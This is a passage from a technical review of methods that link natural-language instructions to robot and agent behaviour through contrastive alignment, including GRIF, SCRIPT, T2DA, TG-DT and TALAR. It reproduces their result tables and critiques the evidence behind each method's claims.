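The halving keeps the output in the range that the later layers expect. At this point the encoder can't represent a change, because swapping s₀ and g leaves the sum the same, so a pan moving left and a pan moving right would get identical vectors. The two copies can become different only during fine-tuning, when one always receives the start and the other the goal. The encoder therefore has to learn the direction of a change from the 7,000 labelled trajectories, with CLIP supplying knowledge of objects and words.

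After this stage, the team froze both encoders and trained the policy to imitate the recorded actions. During this training, z could come from the two images for any trajectory, or from the instruction if the trajectory was labelled. In unlabelled trajectories, the goal image was the last frame half the time and a random earlier frame otherwise. FiLM layers fed z into the policy's image network. Once trained, the policy needs only the instruction and the current camera image.

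### Robot tests

The team tested 15 instructions that were absent from the labelled data, in three scenes. Scene A had a knife, a pepper, a towel and a pot, scene B had a mushroom, a towel, a spoon and a pot, and scene C had only a towel. A person judged each trial, and if the robot tried to grasp the wrong object and moved it, the trial counted as a failure. These are the average success rates over the tasks in each scene:

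| Method | Scene A (8 tasks) | Scene B (3 tasks) | Scene C (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIF | 74% | 87% | 90% |
| BC-Z, adapted to goal images | 34% | 33% | 75% |
| Lynch and Sermanet's joint training | 19% | 27% | 55% |
| Imitation from labelled data only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint training with R3M, a frozen image encoder | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scene A is good evidence of behavioural control, because the same four objects were on the table for eight different instructions. The other methods often failed there by reaching for the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place. In scene C, the three methods that worked at all succeeded every time on the two simplest instructions, moving the towel to the left or to the front.

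The comparison does not isolate the contrastive loss, since the baselines also lacked CLIP and used a frozen sentence encoder. The ablations in scene A isolate it better. Removing the contrastive loss and training the encoders along with the policy instead cut success from 74% to 41%. Removing the unlabelled trajectories cut it to 48%, mostly because the arm became clumsier, not because it misunderstood more instructions. Plain imitation, trained on the same labelled trajectories, scored 0%. The 48% contradicts the paper's conclusion, drawn from the baselines, that a policy has to use unlabelled data to succeed at all on new instructions.

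The paper's evidence on the start image is inconsistent. According to its text, a version whose goal encoder received only the final image failed almost completely. In the appendix, that version averages 41% and the version without CLIP averages 8%. Two swapped column headings would explain the conflict, and also why removing CLIP seems to leave GRIF far worse than the adapted BC-Z, which never had CLIP. Whether or not the headings were swapped, leaving out the start image lowered the average by at least 33 points.

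The team also tested the encoders without the robot. For each new instruction, they checked whether the correct pair of images was among the five closest of 256 candidates, which would happen by chance 2% of the time. The rate was 86% with 7,000 labels, 73% with 3,000 and 52% with 1,000. The robot trials are better evidence, because if the 256 candidates came from many scenes, the encoders could have matched many instructions correctly just by recognising the objects.

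Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LACMA*, applied contrastive alignment at a finer scale in simulated homes. They matched the agent's internal state at every step with the instruction for the current sub-task, using the other sub-tasks as mismatches. They did this because earlier agents often succeeded in familiar rooms without any instruction, having memorised what to do from the camera images. In unfamiliar rooms, the new agent completed 9.2% of test tasks, compared with 4.7% for the agent it was built on. Part of that gain came from also training the agent to predict short patterns of movement, such as a step to the left, before individual actions.

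### Linking language to actions through a third kind of data

GRIF trained on some trajectories that came with instructions. It would be easier to combine two datasets that share only one kind of data, such as one that pairs actions with the states they lead to and another that pairs states with descriptions. A designer who uses contrastive training on both datasets can then compare an action's vector directly with a description's vector, even though no training example contained both an action and a description. Che and Eysenbach (2025), in *The "Law" of the Unconscious Contrastive Learner*, work out when this comparison is justified.

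A dataset of A and B pairs and a dataset of B and C pairs do not, in general, determine how A relates to C. Suppose each variable is 0 or 1, and all four combinations of A and B are equally common, as are all four of B and C. C could then be unrelated to A or always equal to it. Both possibilities produce the same two datasets, so no method can tell them apart without further assumptions.

Che and Eysenbach make three. The first is that once B is known, A tells you nothing more about C. The second is that contrastive training has worked as the theory predicts, so that exp(f(A, B)), where f is the learned similarity, is proportional to how much more likely B is given A than it is overall. From these two assumptions they derive

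p(C | A) / p(C) = K · E_B[ exp( f(A, B) + f(B, C) ) ]

where K is a constant and the average runs over examples of B. This says how strongly A and C go together, but computing it means going through many examples of B. The third assumption removes that step. If the vectors for B have length 1 and are spread evenly over the sphere, and f is the dot product, the average depends only on the length of the sum of A's vector and C's vector. That length grows with their dot product, so comparing A and C directly ranks the options correctly.

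The first assumption also helps explain GRIF's design. Let A be the first image and the action taken there, B the final image and C the instruction. If the final image shows the pan in the middle of the table, the instruction could have been "left" or "right", and the first image would show which. A still carries information about C given B, so the assumption fails. GRIF fixes this by including the first image in B. The first and final images look the same at any pouring speed, so this does not help with "pour the water slowly", which the GRIF paper gives as an example of an instruction its method handles badly.

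When only the third assumption fails, Che and Eysenbach suggest estimating the average from a sample of B. They tested this with CLIP, which links images and text, and CLAP, which links audio and text. Each model has its own text encoder, so there is no reason to expect CLIP's image vectors to be comparable with CLAP's audio vectors. Comparing them directly put the correct match in the top ten 14% of the time. Using several hundred text labels as an intermediate step raised this to 62%. LanguageBind, whose encoders were trained around one shared text encoder, reached 70% by direct comparison. In experiments with artificial data, direct comparison worked well even where the second assumption probably failed, so the three assumptions are sufficient but not always necessary.

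Their control experiment used simulated mazes with descriptions such as "the first column". In one maze, the left half was divided into parallel alleys, and the shortest route to the first column was straight left. An agent that compared actions directly with the description went right and eventually reached the column through a different alley. An agent that averaged over possible future states went left. Across the mazes, averaging improved success rates by 20% to 30%.

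Direct comparison is a problem because "the first column" covers many cells, which it reduces to something like their average. In this invented example, two cells fit the description, and the similarity of an action to a cell reflects how likely the action is to lead there.

| Action | Similarity to cell 1 | Similarity to cell 2 | Direct comparison (mean) | Sum of exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
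| Go left | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 149.4 |
| Go right | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 40.2 |

If the description's vector is the mean of the two cells' vectors, direct comparison favours going right, which is moderately good for both cells. But the agent only has to reach one of them, so the correct choice is going left, which the sum of exponentials favours. Household instructions such as "put the cup on the shelf" are ambiguous in the same way. GRIF is probably less exposed to this problem because its policy was also trained with instruction vectors as input and could learn how to use them.

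### Sentences in a policy built for images

Some designers hope to skip that practice. If a policy has learned to reach goal images encoded by CLIP, they can replace the image vector with the CLIP vector of a sentence and see whether the policy still works. Hamm (2026) tested this on a simulated arm with a drawer, a small block and a large cylinder in *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University. A frozen CLIP encoded the current image and the goal, and the policy received only the resulting vectors. The policy learned by contrastive reinforcement learning, in which one network scores how likely an action is to lead to a goal and the policy learns to choose actions with high scores.

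Hamm tested two policies that succeeded 76% and 70% of the time with goal images. When sentences replaced the images, with no further training, they succeeded 25% and 34% of the time. Hamm takes this as confirmation that images and text can share CLIP's space, but the confirmation is weak because the policies weren't also tested with wrong or meaningless sentences. Each of the five tasks had its own starting scene, and a policy may close a drawer simply because it starts open. For comparison, Lynch and Sermanet's agent completed about 28% of its tasks when the instructions were in languages it had never learned.

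A large drop is unsurprising because CLIP places images and sentences in separate regions of its vector space, and the policy had never trained on goals in the sentence region. In Hamm's scenes, even a matching image and sentence had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. CLIP also had trouble with the simulator's images. When Hamm used an image's vector to look for the sentence describing it, the correct one came up no more often than chance.

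Hamm then froze all of the network except the part that processes goals, and trained that part on sentences. Each sentence listed facts about the desired state, such as the block being on the drawer and the drawer being closed. For comparison, another version received the same facts as a list of zeros and ones. The three composite tasks could also be split into one goal per skill, with the simulator supplying the correct sequence.

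| Goal input | One goal for the whole task | One goal per skill, in sequence | Each skill tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP vector of an image | 73% | 54% | 74% |
| CLIP vector of a sentence | 48% | 58% | about 82% |
| List of zeros and ones | 35% | 52% | about 74% |

An existing policy that received raw goal images scored about 76%. Hamm's main comparison is between that figure and the 58% for sentences, but the sentences were used with a perfect planner and the goal images were not. Without the planner, a sentence scored 48% and a CLIP image 73%. Sentences were good enough to specify a single skill but did worse than images when one sentence had to describe the outcome of several skills.

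The sentences did better than the list of zeros and ones, although both contained the same facts. Hamm attributes the gap to the encoding. Another possible cause is that the network for sentences started from one already trained on CLIP image vectors, whereas the list had a different length and needed a new input layer.

One of Hamm's results is a reason for caution about retrieval tests like the one in the GRIF paper. Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder with LoRA on images from the simulator raised its accuracy at finding the right sentence from 1–2% to 14%. But the best policy built on the fine-tuned encoder succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the one built on the original. The policy with the fine-tuned encoder did better on single skills and worse on sequences. The original encoder supported a fairly capable policy even though its retrieval was at chance level, presumably because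 the trained layers on top could use differences between vectors that barely affect cosine similarity.

These figures are imprecise. Hamm reports the best checkpoint for each of two selected policies, but success on a task typically changed by about 15 points between checkpoints. Five trials on one task also failed the success criterion even though the robot had reached the stated goal. The gap between 48% and 73% is probably real, but a difference of four or five points means little.

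### One aligner as reward and as measure

A trained alignment between text and behaviour can also score how well a policy followed an instruction. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this in *SCRIPT* for a simulated humanoid that acts out written descriptions of movements. They trained the aligner with a contrastive loss on recorded movements and their descriptions, then froze it. One half turns a sequence of body states into a 512-number vector, and the other applies a single linear layer to CLIP's pooled vector for the description.

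The policy learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. At the end of each attempt, part of its reward was the log-probability that the aligner gave to the correct description among all the descriptions in the batch. Zhang and colleagues then used the same frozen aligner to measure how well the finished policy followed its instructions. The main score is how often a movement's vector is closest to the vector of its own description.

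| Behaviour scored | Own description ranked first |
|---|---|
| Recorded human movements, replayed in the simulator | 65.1% |
| SCRIPT after imitation | 42.9% |
| SCRIPT after reinforcement learning | 43.5% |
| CLoSD, the best earlier system tested | 37.0% |

Using the aligner for both the reward and the test is a problem because reinforcement learning can find movements that the aligner scores highly by mistake, and the test will then count them as successes. There is little sign that this happened here, since the score rose by only 0.6 points and SCRIPT was already ahead of the earlier systems after imitation alone, before the aligner had any influence on its training. The problem affects the ablation more. Removing the text reward lowered the rate at which the correct description ranked in the top three from 69.3% to 64.9%, which shows that training on the aligner's score improves that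 score, but not that a person would find the movements more faithful.

The scores would be weak evidence even with a separate aligner of the same design. Recorded human movements, which should match their descriptions almost by definition, ranked first only 65.1% of the time. Some of those errors may come from batches with several similar descriptions, but they still make the measure noisy. The measure is also lenient, because a movement only has to fit its own description better than the others in the batch. If the instruction is to walk clockwise and no other description mentions walking in a circle, a humanoid that walks anticlockwise may still rank first.

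The most serious limitation is that the aligner receives only CLIP's pooled text vector. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier policies for relying on that vector, which they argue can obscure verbs, body parts and modifiers, and they give their own policy the individual token vectors as well. If two descriptions have nearly the same pooled vector, the aligner will give a movement almost the same score for both, so neither the reward nor the test can reliably detect that the humanoid used the wrong arm or turned the wrong way.

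## Text-to-Decision Agent: training the text encoder against trajectories

Text-to-Decision Agent (T2DA), presented by Zhang and colleagues at NeurIPS 2025, tunes its text encoder to match an instruction with a trajectory that includes the reward at every step. GRIF matched instructions with changes in the scene, and SCRIPT matched descriptions with movements.

Text-to-Decision Agent belongs to offline meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded trajectories of many related tasks, without further trial and error, and then faces a new task from the same family. Earlier methods identified the new task from a few good trajectories of it or from a period of exploration. Zhang and colleagues argue that such data can be hard or impossible to get for an unseen task, whereas a person can describe the task in a sentence.

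They train a trajectory encoder first, then the text encoder, then the policy, and freeze each part before training the next.

### A vector that predicts rewards

The trajectory encoder φ takes in a whole trajectory τ, meaning the states, actions and rewards of one attempt. A linear layer turns each of these into a token of 256 numbers, and a six-layer transformer updates each token using the others. Another linear layer maps the average of the tokens to the vector z. Given z, a state and an action, one small network, R, predicts the reward and another, T, predicts the next state. Together they form a world model, a learned approximation of the environment.

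The two networks have to predict a second trajectory τ* of the same task, not the one that produced z:

L = E[ Σₜ (r*ₜ − R(s*ₜ, a*ₜ; z))² + ‖s*ₜ₊₁ − T(s*ₜ, a*ₜ; z)‖² ], with z = φ(τ)

The starred states, actions and rewards come from τ*. The method uses two trajectories because an encoder that only has to reproduce its own input can copy it without learning the task. In Point-Robot, the simplest environment in the paper, a point moves around a square for 20 steps, and its reward at each step is minus its distance to a goal. If the goal is at (0.3, 0.4), the reward at the origin is −0.5. The encoder could store all 20 rewards in its 256 output numbers, and R could read them back without the encoding representing the goal.

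That list is little help with a second trajectory that passes through (0.3, 0), where the reward is −0.4. The goal's location is more useful, and the encoder can infer it from the rewards. A reward of −0.5 at the origin puts the goal on a circle of radius 0.5 around the origin. A reward at another position narrows this to at most two points, and a reward at a third position, off the line through the first two, leaves one. Once z encodes the goal's location, R can predict the reward anywhere.

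Zhang and colleagues call the result a "dynamics-aware" embedding, but in Point-Robot and the two main locomotion environments, the physics is the same for every task and only the reward differs. Training z to predict the next state therefore adds no information about which task it is, and the useful part of z summarizes the reward rule.

This has a practical advantage over GRIF, which must treat the end of a trajectory as the intended goal. If a simulated ant walks north when the task is to walk east, its rewards still show that north was wrong, so T2DA can learn about a task from failed attempts. However, it needs a reward for every step, which collections of human demonstrations don't usually include. The loss also doesn't encourage z to encode how a task was carried out, since R and T receive the action as an input.

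### Matching sentences to trajectories

In the second stage, the trajectory encoder stays frozen and the text encoder ψ, which starts from CLIP, BERT or T5, learns to produce vectors that match its output. Two learned matrices project the trajectory vectors and the sentence vectors into a common space, where the contrastive loss described earlier compares them. In the standard form of that loss, for a batch of N pairs, the probability of matching trajectory k to its own sentence lₖ is

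p(lₖ | τₖ) = exp(sim(τₖ, lₖ)) / Σᵢ exp(sim(τₖ, lᵢ))

Here sim is the scaled cosine similarity. The sum runs over every sentence in the batch, or over every trajectory in the other direction.

The paper prints a different denominator, Σᵢ exp(sim(τᵢ, lᵢ)), which sums only the matched pairs. With this denominator, the loss would be lowest when all the matched pairs were equally similar, whether their similarity was high or low, and the mismatched pairs would have no effect. The printed formula is almost certainly a notation error, because the surrounding text describes choosing among all N × N pairings and lowering the similarity of the N² − N wrong ones.

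Zhang and colleagues tune ψ with LoRA. For CLIP's text encoder, this means training 589,824 parameters out of about 64 million, or 0.93%. Full fine-tuning gave nearly identical returns. LoRA's saving is small in absolute terms, since the whole encoder takes up only 243 megabytes. LoRA also doesn't constrain training much here, because the locomotion environments have only 45 training sentences each, or about 13,000 trainable parameters per sentence. The experiments do not test whether LoRA preserves the encoder's handling of other sentences better than full fine-tuning does.

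### Two policies on the same text vector

The third stage also freezes the text encoder and trains a policy that takes ψ(l) as its task representation. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of this policy.

The transformer version of T2DA builds on Decision Transformer, which treats control as sequence prediction. Decision Transformer predicts the next action from recent states and actions and the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come. The recorded data contains good and bad attempts, which differ in return-to-go, so at test time the user asks for a good attempt by setting a high target. T2DA puts the text vector at the front of the input sequence as a prompt token.

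The diffusion version starts from random noise and refines it in 20 steps into a plan of upcoming states and actions. It carries out the first action and then plans again. The text vector and the target return enter through learned scales and shifts, much as in FiLM. At each refinement step, the network estimates the noise ε to remove both with and without this information, and combines the two estimates:

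ε̂ = ε(x) + w · [ ε(x, return, ψ(l)) − ε(x) ]

A value of w above 1 exaggerates whatever difference the instruction and the target return make.

The transformer version gets some information about a new task from rewards as well as text. After each step, it subtracts the reward it just received from its target return. In Ant-Dir, the reward measures speed in the right direction, so the updated target gives a clue to that direction. The version without text gets the same clue and does badly, so the clue cannot help much on its own.

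### Results on unseen tasks

The tests use four main environments. Three of them have 45 training tasks and 5 test tasks each, and one sentence template each:

| Environment | What varies | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Robot | Goal position in a square | "Please navigate to the goal position of" + coordinates |
| Cheetah-Vel | Running speed, from 0.075 to 3.0 | "Please run at the target velocity of" + number |
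| Ant-Dir | Walking direction, from 0 to 2π | "Please walk toward the target direction of" + number |

In the fourth, Meta-World, a simulated robot arm manipulates different objects, and the task descriptions are short, such as "press button from top". It has 18 training tasks. The paper's text gives the number of test tasks as 4, but the table in the latest version lists 6.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learning agent on each task and recorded 200 trajectories. The "Mixed" data comes from agents at all stages of training, and the "Expert" data comes only from agents that had finished training. The table shows average returns on unseen tasks after training on Mixed data, where higher is better. The last row is for a simulated humanoid, which they added in an appendix.

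| Environment | T2DA, transformer | T2DA, diffusion | BC-Z, adapted | Best method without language | Decision Transformer without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Robot | −7.2 | −8.4 | −15.5 | −11.4 | −16.9 |
| Cheetah-Vel | −70.3 | −60.4 | −107.4 | −92.6 | −147.6 |
| Ant-Dir | 970.3 | 570.6 | 700.0 | 407.3 | 261.8 |
| Meta-World | 1274.5 | 1376.4 | 1053.8 | 1005.2 | 970.4 |
| Humanoid | 610.4 | 575.4 | 531.7 | 520.3 | 520.3 |

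The transformer version beats BC-Z and the methods without language in all five rows. The diffusion version clearly fails only on Ant-Dir, where it scores 570.6, well below BC-Z's 700.0 and the 786.9 of BAKU, a multi-task imitation policy with a transformer and a language input. This result contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that both versions consistently outperform the baselines. Both versions use the same kind of aligned text vector, so the 400-point gap between them there must come from the policies.

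Returns are hard to interpret in two of these environments. Meta-World gives a reward of up to 10 per step for 200 steps, so the maximum return is 2,000, and it rewards partial progress such as reaching for the right object. A return of 1,376 could mean that the arm finished most tasks or got part of the way through all of them. The paper doesn't report success rates.

The Point-Robot figures don't fit the paper's description of the environment. If the point starts in the middle of a square with sides of length 1, its average distance from a random goal is about 0.38, so a point that never moved would score about −7.7 over 20 steps. That is better than all the baselines and nearly as good as T2DA. Perhaps the real square was larger, or the five test goals were unusually far from the start. The ranking of the methods may well be right, but it is hard to say how close any of them came to solving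 the task.

The methods without language were also at a disadvantage. Most of them normally infer the task from sample data or a warm-up period, but Zhang and colleagues removed both so that no method had data from the test task. T2DA still received a sentence that identified the task exactly. The comparison therefore shows that a description is better than no information about the task, but it doesn't show that a description can replace demonstrations.

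BC-Z is a more informative baseline because it received the same sentences. Zhang and colleagues adapted it by replacing its video encoder with T2DA's trajectory encoder. This version keeps an alignment term like the original's, which does not push mismatched pairs apart. Unlike T2DA, it also receives no target return, so it imitates good and bad attempts alike. That could explain much of its deficit on Mixed data. Expert data contains few bad attempts, yet BC-Z trained on it still scored only 935.5 on Meta-World, compared with 1387.7 for the diffusion version of T2DA. The lack of a target return is unlikely to be the main problem.

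*Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the transformer version of T2DA as the strongest published baseline that uses language.

### How much of the gain comes from alignment

Zhang and colleagues also removed the parts of T2DA one at a time. In the "no world-model pretraining" version, the trajectory encoder learned only from the contrastive loss, at the same time as the text encoder. In the "no alignment" version, the policy received vectors from an ordinary frozen text encoder.

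| Version | Ant-Dir, transformer | Ant-Dir, diffusion | Point-Robot, transformer | Point-Robot, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full T2DA | 963.4 | 568.0 | −7.2 | −8.4 |
| No world-model pretraining | 891.0 | 544.1 | −7.7 | −9.5 |
| No alignment | 792.3 | 513.8 | −9.2 | −10.1 |
| No text | 242.6 | 135.1 | −16.9 | −17.2 |
| Share of the total gain that unaligned text provides | 76% | 87% | 79% | 81% |

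On Ant-Dir, the full transformer version of T2DA scores 720.8 points higher than the version without text. A frozen, off-the-shelf text encoder provides 549.7 of those points, contrastive alignment adds 98.7, and world-model pretraining adds 72.4. For the diffusion version, the frozen encoder provides 378.7 of the 432.9 points gained. T2DA's new components therefore account for about a quarter of the improvement in the transformer version and about an eighth in the diffusion version.

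The remaining gap could still matter to a user. The average covers only five test directions, so if the unaligned policy followed four perfectly and earned nothing on the fifth, its return would fall by 20%, close to the 18% in the table. It would fall by a similar amount if the ant walked about 35° off course every time. Results for each direction would distinguish these two very different faults.

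The ablation covers only Point-Robot and Ant-Dir, where the instructions differ only in one or two numbers. The paper doesn't show how much alignment adds on Meta-World, the one environment where the instructions contain different verbs and objects.

Another experiment tested whether the stages need to be trained separately. Training the trajectory encoder and the text encoder together lowered the Meta-World return from 1274.5 to 1008. Training the policy along with them lowered it to 817.3, below the 970.4 of a Decision Transformer with no language input. On Point-Robot, training all three together gave −16.3, about the same as using no text. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate stages because they are more stable. One possible explanation is that a text encoder has trouble matching trajectory vectors that are still changing, and the policy then learns to ignore the text.

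Joint training does not always fail, however. Zhang, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Transformers As Zero-Shot Learners via Text-Behavior Alignment*, trained text encoder, trajectory encoder and policy together in a similar system called TG-DT. It uses the standard contrastive loss plus a matching loss, for which a network with cross-attention reads a description and a trajectory together and classifies them as matched or mismatched. These are its returns with Expert data:

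| Version | Cheetah, forward or backward | Cheetah-Vel | Ant-Dir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 958.4 | −21.4 | 383.4 |
| Matching loss only | 936.8 | −24.6 | 322.1 |
| Contrastive loss only | 875.2 | −46.6 | 298.7 |
| Neither | 859.4 | −55.7 | 133.6 |

The scores are not comparable with T2DA's, because the episodes and data differ, and the first column uses the same two tasks for training and testing. On Ant-Dir, removing both alignment losses reduces TG-DT's return by about two thirds, while T2DA's transformer version lost less than a fifth. The descriptions may explain the difference. T2DA's sentences contain little besides the number, while TG-DT gives the direction within a paragraph that also covers the robot, the episode length, the expected return and the return of the particular attempt. A frozen encoder's vector for such a paragraph probably reflects the direction only weakly,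 so alignment makes a larger difference.

The matching loss was more useful than the contrastive one in every column. TG-DT's policy reuses the cross-attention layers that the matching loss trains, so that loss also directly trains part of the policy to use the text. The result therefore need not mean that classification is a better way to align text with behaviour.

T2DA's second stage consists entirely of explicitly aligning text with trajectories, so Zhang, Martinez and colleagues seem mistaken in criticising it for aligning them only implicitly. They are right that T2DA gives good and bad attempts at a task the same description. But one description per task suits its trajectory encoder, which is meant to recover the reward rule regardless of how good an attempt was.

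### CLIP, BERT and T5

T2DA did equally well whether its text encoder started from CLIP, BERT or a small T5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method can draw on the semantic understanding in different language models. The result could also mean that the task requires too little understanding for the choice of model to matter. In the locomotion environments, the encoder only has to extract a number from a fixed place in a fixed sentence, and it is trained directly on 45 examples.

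Comparing the three encoders without alignment would have shown whether their pretrained vectors differ in how much information about the task they preserve, since tuning may have removed such differences. Testing an encoder with the same architecture but random starting weights would have shown whether pretraining makes any difference after alignment. Hill and colleagues included a control of that kind in 2020.

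### When two trajectories of one task count as a mismatch

The contrastive loss treats a sentence and a trajectory as a match only if they were drawn as a pair. T2DA's procedure for the second stage draws pairs at random from the training data and does not require them to come from different tasks. With 18 Meta-World tasks, a random batch of 8 has an 84% chance of including some task twice, and a batch of 19 always does. When a task repeats, the loss counts a sentence from one pair and the trajectory from the other as a mismatch, even though they belong to the same task. Such an error is called a false negative.

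This does limited harm when the sentences are identical. Suppose an invented batch has two trajectories for "open drawer" and one for each of two other tasks. If correct pairs have a similarity of 4 and wrong ones 0, each drawer trajectory gets a probability of 54.6/111.2, or 0.49, given the sentence. For the first copy of the sentence, the loss pulls the vector towards trajectory A and away from trajectory B, and for the second copy it does the reverse. Both copies have the same vector, so the two effects largely cancel, and training draws the sentence towards both trajectories equally. The main drawback is that the loss can't fall below log 2, about 0.69, for those pairs, so its value is a poor guide to how good the alignment is.

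False negatives are more harmful when the two sentences are paraphrases, because their vectors differ and the two effects no longer cancel. T2DA avoids this problem because it has only one caption per task, but adding paraphrases to make it more robust would introduce it.

Neighbouring tasks cause a milder form of the same problem. Directions of 1.50 and 1.52 radians are about one degree apart and require nearly the same walk. Yet the contrastive loss pushes hardest on plausible mismatches between text and trajectory, so it separates similar tasks that should have similar embeddings. The frozen trajectory encoder partly protects against this, because its vectors for the two directions stay close together whatever the text encoder does. When Zhang and colleagues left out world-model pretraining, the trajectory encoder learned from the contrastive loss alone and lost that protection, which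 may partly explain why returns fell.

The simplest remedy is to draw at most one trajectory per task, which T2DA already does when it trains its policies, where it matters less. *BIT-Nav* (2026), on navigation, instead fills each batch with six complete groups of ten trajectories that share a start and destination, so every trajectory has nine matches and 50 mismatches. TG-DT draws its mismatches mainly from other tasks and softens the targets, so that a plausible mismatch may keep some probability instead of having to reach zero. Of the three remedies, only soft targets would also help with values as close as 1.50 and 1.52.

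### A ring of directions

Two plots provide the most striking evidence that alignment changes what the text vectors represent. Zhang and colleagues made them with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a page and tries to keep close neighbours close, and coloured each point by task. After alignment, the sentences for Ant-Dir form a ring ordered by direction, and those for Cheetah-Vel form a line from slow to fast.

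The ring is more interesting than the line because an encoder that had only learned to sort numbers would arrange the directions in a line. Directions of 0.05 and 6.25 radians are only about 5° apart, since a full circle is about 6.28, but as written numbers they are at opposite ends of the range. To close the ring, the encoder has to place "0.05" next to "6.25", and it can only have learned this from the trajectories, in which the two tasks have nearly the same rewards. The contrastive loss does not require neighbouring tasks to be close, so the order must come from the frozen trajectory encoder, as expected from the two-stage design.

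A plot is still weak evidence for how accurate the geometry is, because t-SNE distorts long distances and can make a rough order look tidy. The paper could easily have reported the correlation between distances among text vectors and differences in direction, separately for training and test sentences. A good correlation on the training sentences would show only that the encoder had fitted 45 examples. The plots can also hide order. The unaligned text vectors look much less orderly, yet a policy that used them got 82% of the full return on Ant-Dir, so they must contain a good deal of usable order.

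The returns on unseen directions are better evidence, but these directions are close to the training ones, which makes the test easier. With 45 training directions spread at random around a circle, a new one is on average only about 4° from the nearest. An ant that followed the nearest training direction instead would lose about 0.25% of its forward reward. To score well, the text encoder only has to place an unfamiliar number near the right familiar ones, without representing the direction precisely or extrapolating.

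A useful control would have skipped the text encoder and given the policy the number itself, or the sine and cosine of the angle for Ant-Dir. That input matches the task geometry perfectly by construction. If the policy also scored 970 with it, alignment would have recovered all the task information in the sentence. If it scored much higher, the encoder would still be losing information. The control would also have shown that, in these three environments, language is an indirect way of passing one or two numbers to a policy.

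None of the experiments tested wording invariance. Within an environment, every word except the number is constant, so the encoder can ignore "walk", "toward" and "direction" without any loss. Zhang and colleagues' released code trains and saves a separate aligned encoder for each environment, so the Ant-Dir encoder never has to distinguish walking from running. It could respond to "head north-east" or "go at about 45 degrees" in almost any way. Zhang, Martinez and colleagues concede that the fixed template in TG-DT makes it less robust to free-form language. The same surely applies to T2DA, although the T2DA paper lists only the small datasets and the lack of real robots as limitations.

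### The faucet

Meta-World is a better test of meaning because its held-out instructions recombine verbs and objects. "Push and close drawer" is new, but the training set includes "open drawer" and "push and close window". "Press handle down sideways" adds one word to a training instruction.

The hardest of these instructions is probably "rotate faucet counter-clockwise". The nearest training instruction, "rotate faucet clockwise", has the same verb and object but calls for the opposite movement. A policy that followed the nearest training instruction would go to the right object and turn it the wrong way, although the same strategy is nearly perfect in Ant-Dir.

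In training, the encoder matched both directions of rotation to trajectories, but only for the door, whose instructions are "lock door by rotating clockwise" and "unlock door by rotating counter-clockwise". If changing "clockwise" to "counter-clockwise" shifts the vector in the same way for a faucet as for a lock, the new sentence will get a suitable embedding. The policy must then turn a faucet in a direction it has never practised with one.

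The second stage of T2DA is well suited to separating such pairs. Locking and unlocking the door earn rewards for opposite movements, so the trajectory encoder should give them clearly different vectors, and with only 18 tasks the two often appear in the same batch. *CWM* (2026) uses contrastive training to judge whether actions are physically sensible in a text-based science simulator. It classes one-word swaps such as "heat the water" and "cool the water" as the hardest mismatches and reserves them for evaluation. T2DA trains on several similar pairs, including "push and open window" and "push and close window".

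We don't know whether this carries over to the faucet, because Zhang and colleagues report only an average over all the held-out Meta-World tasks. An arm that reached for the faucet and turned it the wrong way could still collect part of the reward, so the average could be good even if this happened. Even a high return on the faucet task would not show whether the arm was following the word or had inferred the direction from the state of the faucet. A direct test would start the arm from the same state twice, once with each instruction, and record which way the handle turned.

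## InCLET and TeNet: imagined outcomes and generated policy weights

T2DA trains its text encoder against trajectories, which puts more task content into the embedding. InCLET and TeNet can both use a frozen language model. In InCLET, the model describes imagined states of the world before and after the task, and its hidden states while processing those descriptions become the task representation. TeNet uses an ordinary text embedding to generate the policy's weights, so the robot needs no language input once it starts moving.

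### TALAR: learning a code for the task

InCLET follows TALAR, an earlier system from the same university, which Pang, Yang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2023 in *Natural Language Instruction-following with Task-related Language Development and Translation*. In reinforcement learning with varied instructions, the policy has to work out which sentences mean the same thing while it is still learning to act. TALAR separates the two jobs by translating each sentence into a short binary code, the "task language", before the policy receives it.

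A generator network learns the code from examples that each contain an earlier state, a later state and a sentence describing the change. It turns the two states into bits. Some bits record whether a learned relation holds, and the rest are one-hot codes for the objects involved, so 1 100 010 could mean that the relation holds between the first object and the second. The generator learns the relations and objects without labels, by producing codes that help a second network predict the next word of the sentence from its start. For example, after "Move the red ball to the left of the", the second network needs the code to predict that the next word is "blue".

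A translator, made of a frozen BERT and some trained layers, then learns to predict the code from the sentence alone. The policy trains on the translator's output.

In an earlier preprint, *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give exact success rates for a version that learned the code by filling in masked words and used a different translator. They tested it in CLEVR-Robot, a simulation in which the agent pushes one of five coloured balls to a given side of another. There were 80 goals and 18 sentence patterns, half of them for training.

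| Task input | Training sentences | New patterns | Training sentences with errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALAR | 99.9% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| One-hot code for each sentence | 86.5% | 47.6% | 62.1% |
| BERT, reduced to a binary vector | 64.0% | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| BERT, reduced to a continuous vector | 60.7% | 54.0% | 57.5% |

The binary BERT policy did no worse on new patterns than on familiar ones, but it had not learned the tasks well in its 2 million training steps. Hill and colleagues' BERT agents did master their training commands, but over millions of episodes.

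The one-hot row is a useful baseline because each sentence has its own code, so the code for a new sentence should be meaningless to the policy. The policy still succeeded 47.6% of the time, presumably because balls often end up on the correct side of each other by accident. The continuous BERT policy's 54.0% is only 6.4 points higher, which shows little understanding of new wording. The test wording was also close to the training wording, with "Push the red ball in front of the blue ball" becoming "Move the red ball in front of the blue ball".

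Having a code to translate into seems to matter more than the relations and objects in it. Replacing the structured code with an unstructured binary or continuous vector left success on new patterns almost unchanged, at 77.1% and 78.1%. The structured code did clearly better than the continuous one only on sentences with errors, where it scored 76.3% compared with 66.3%.

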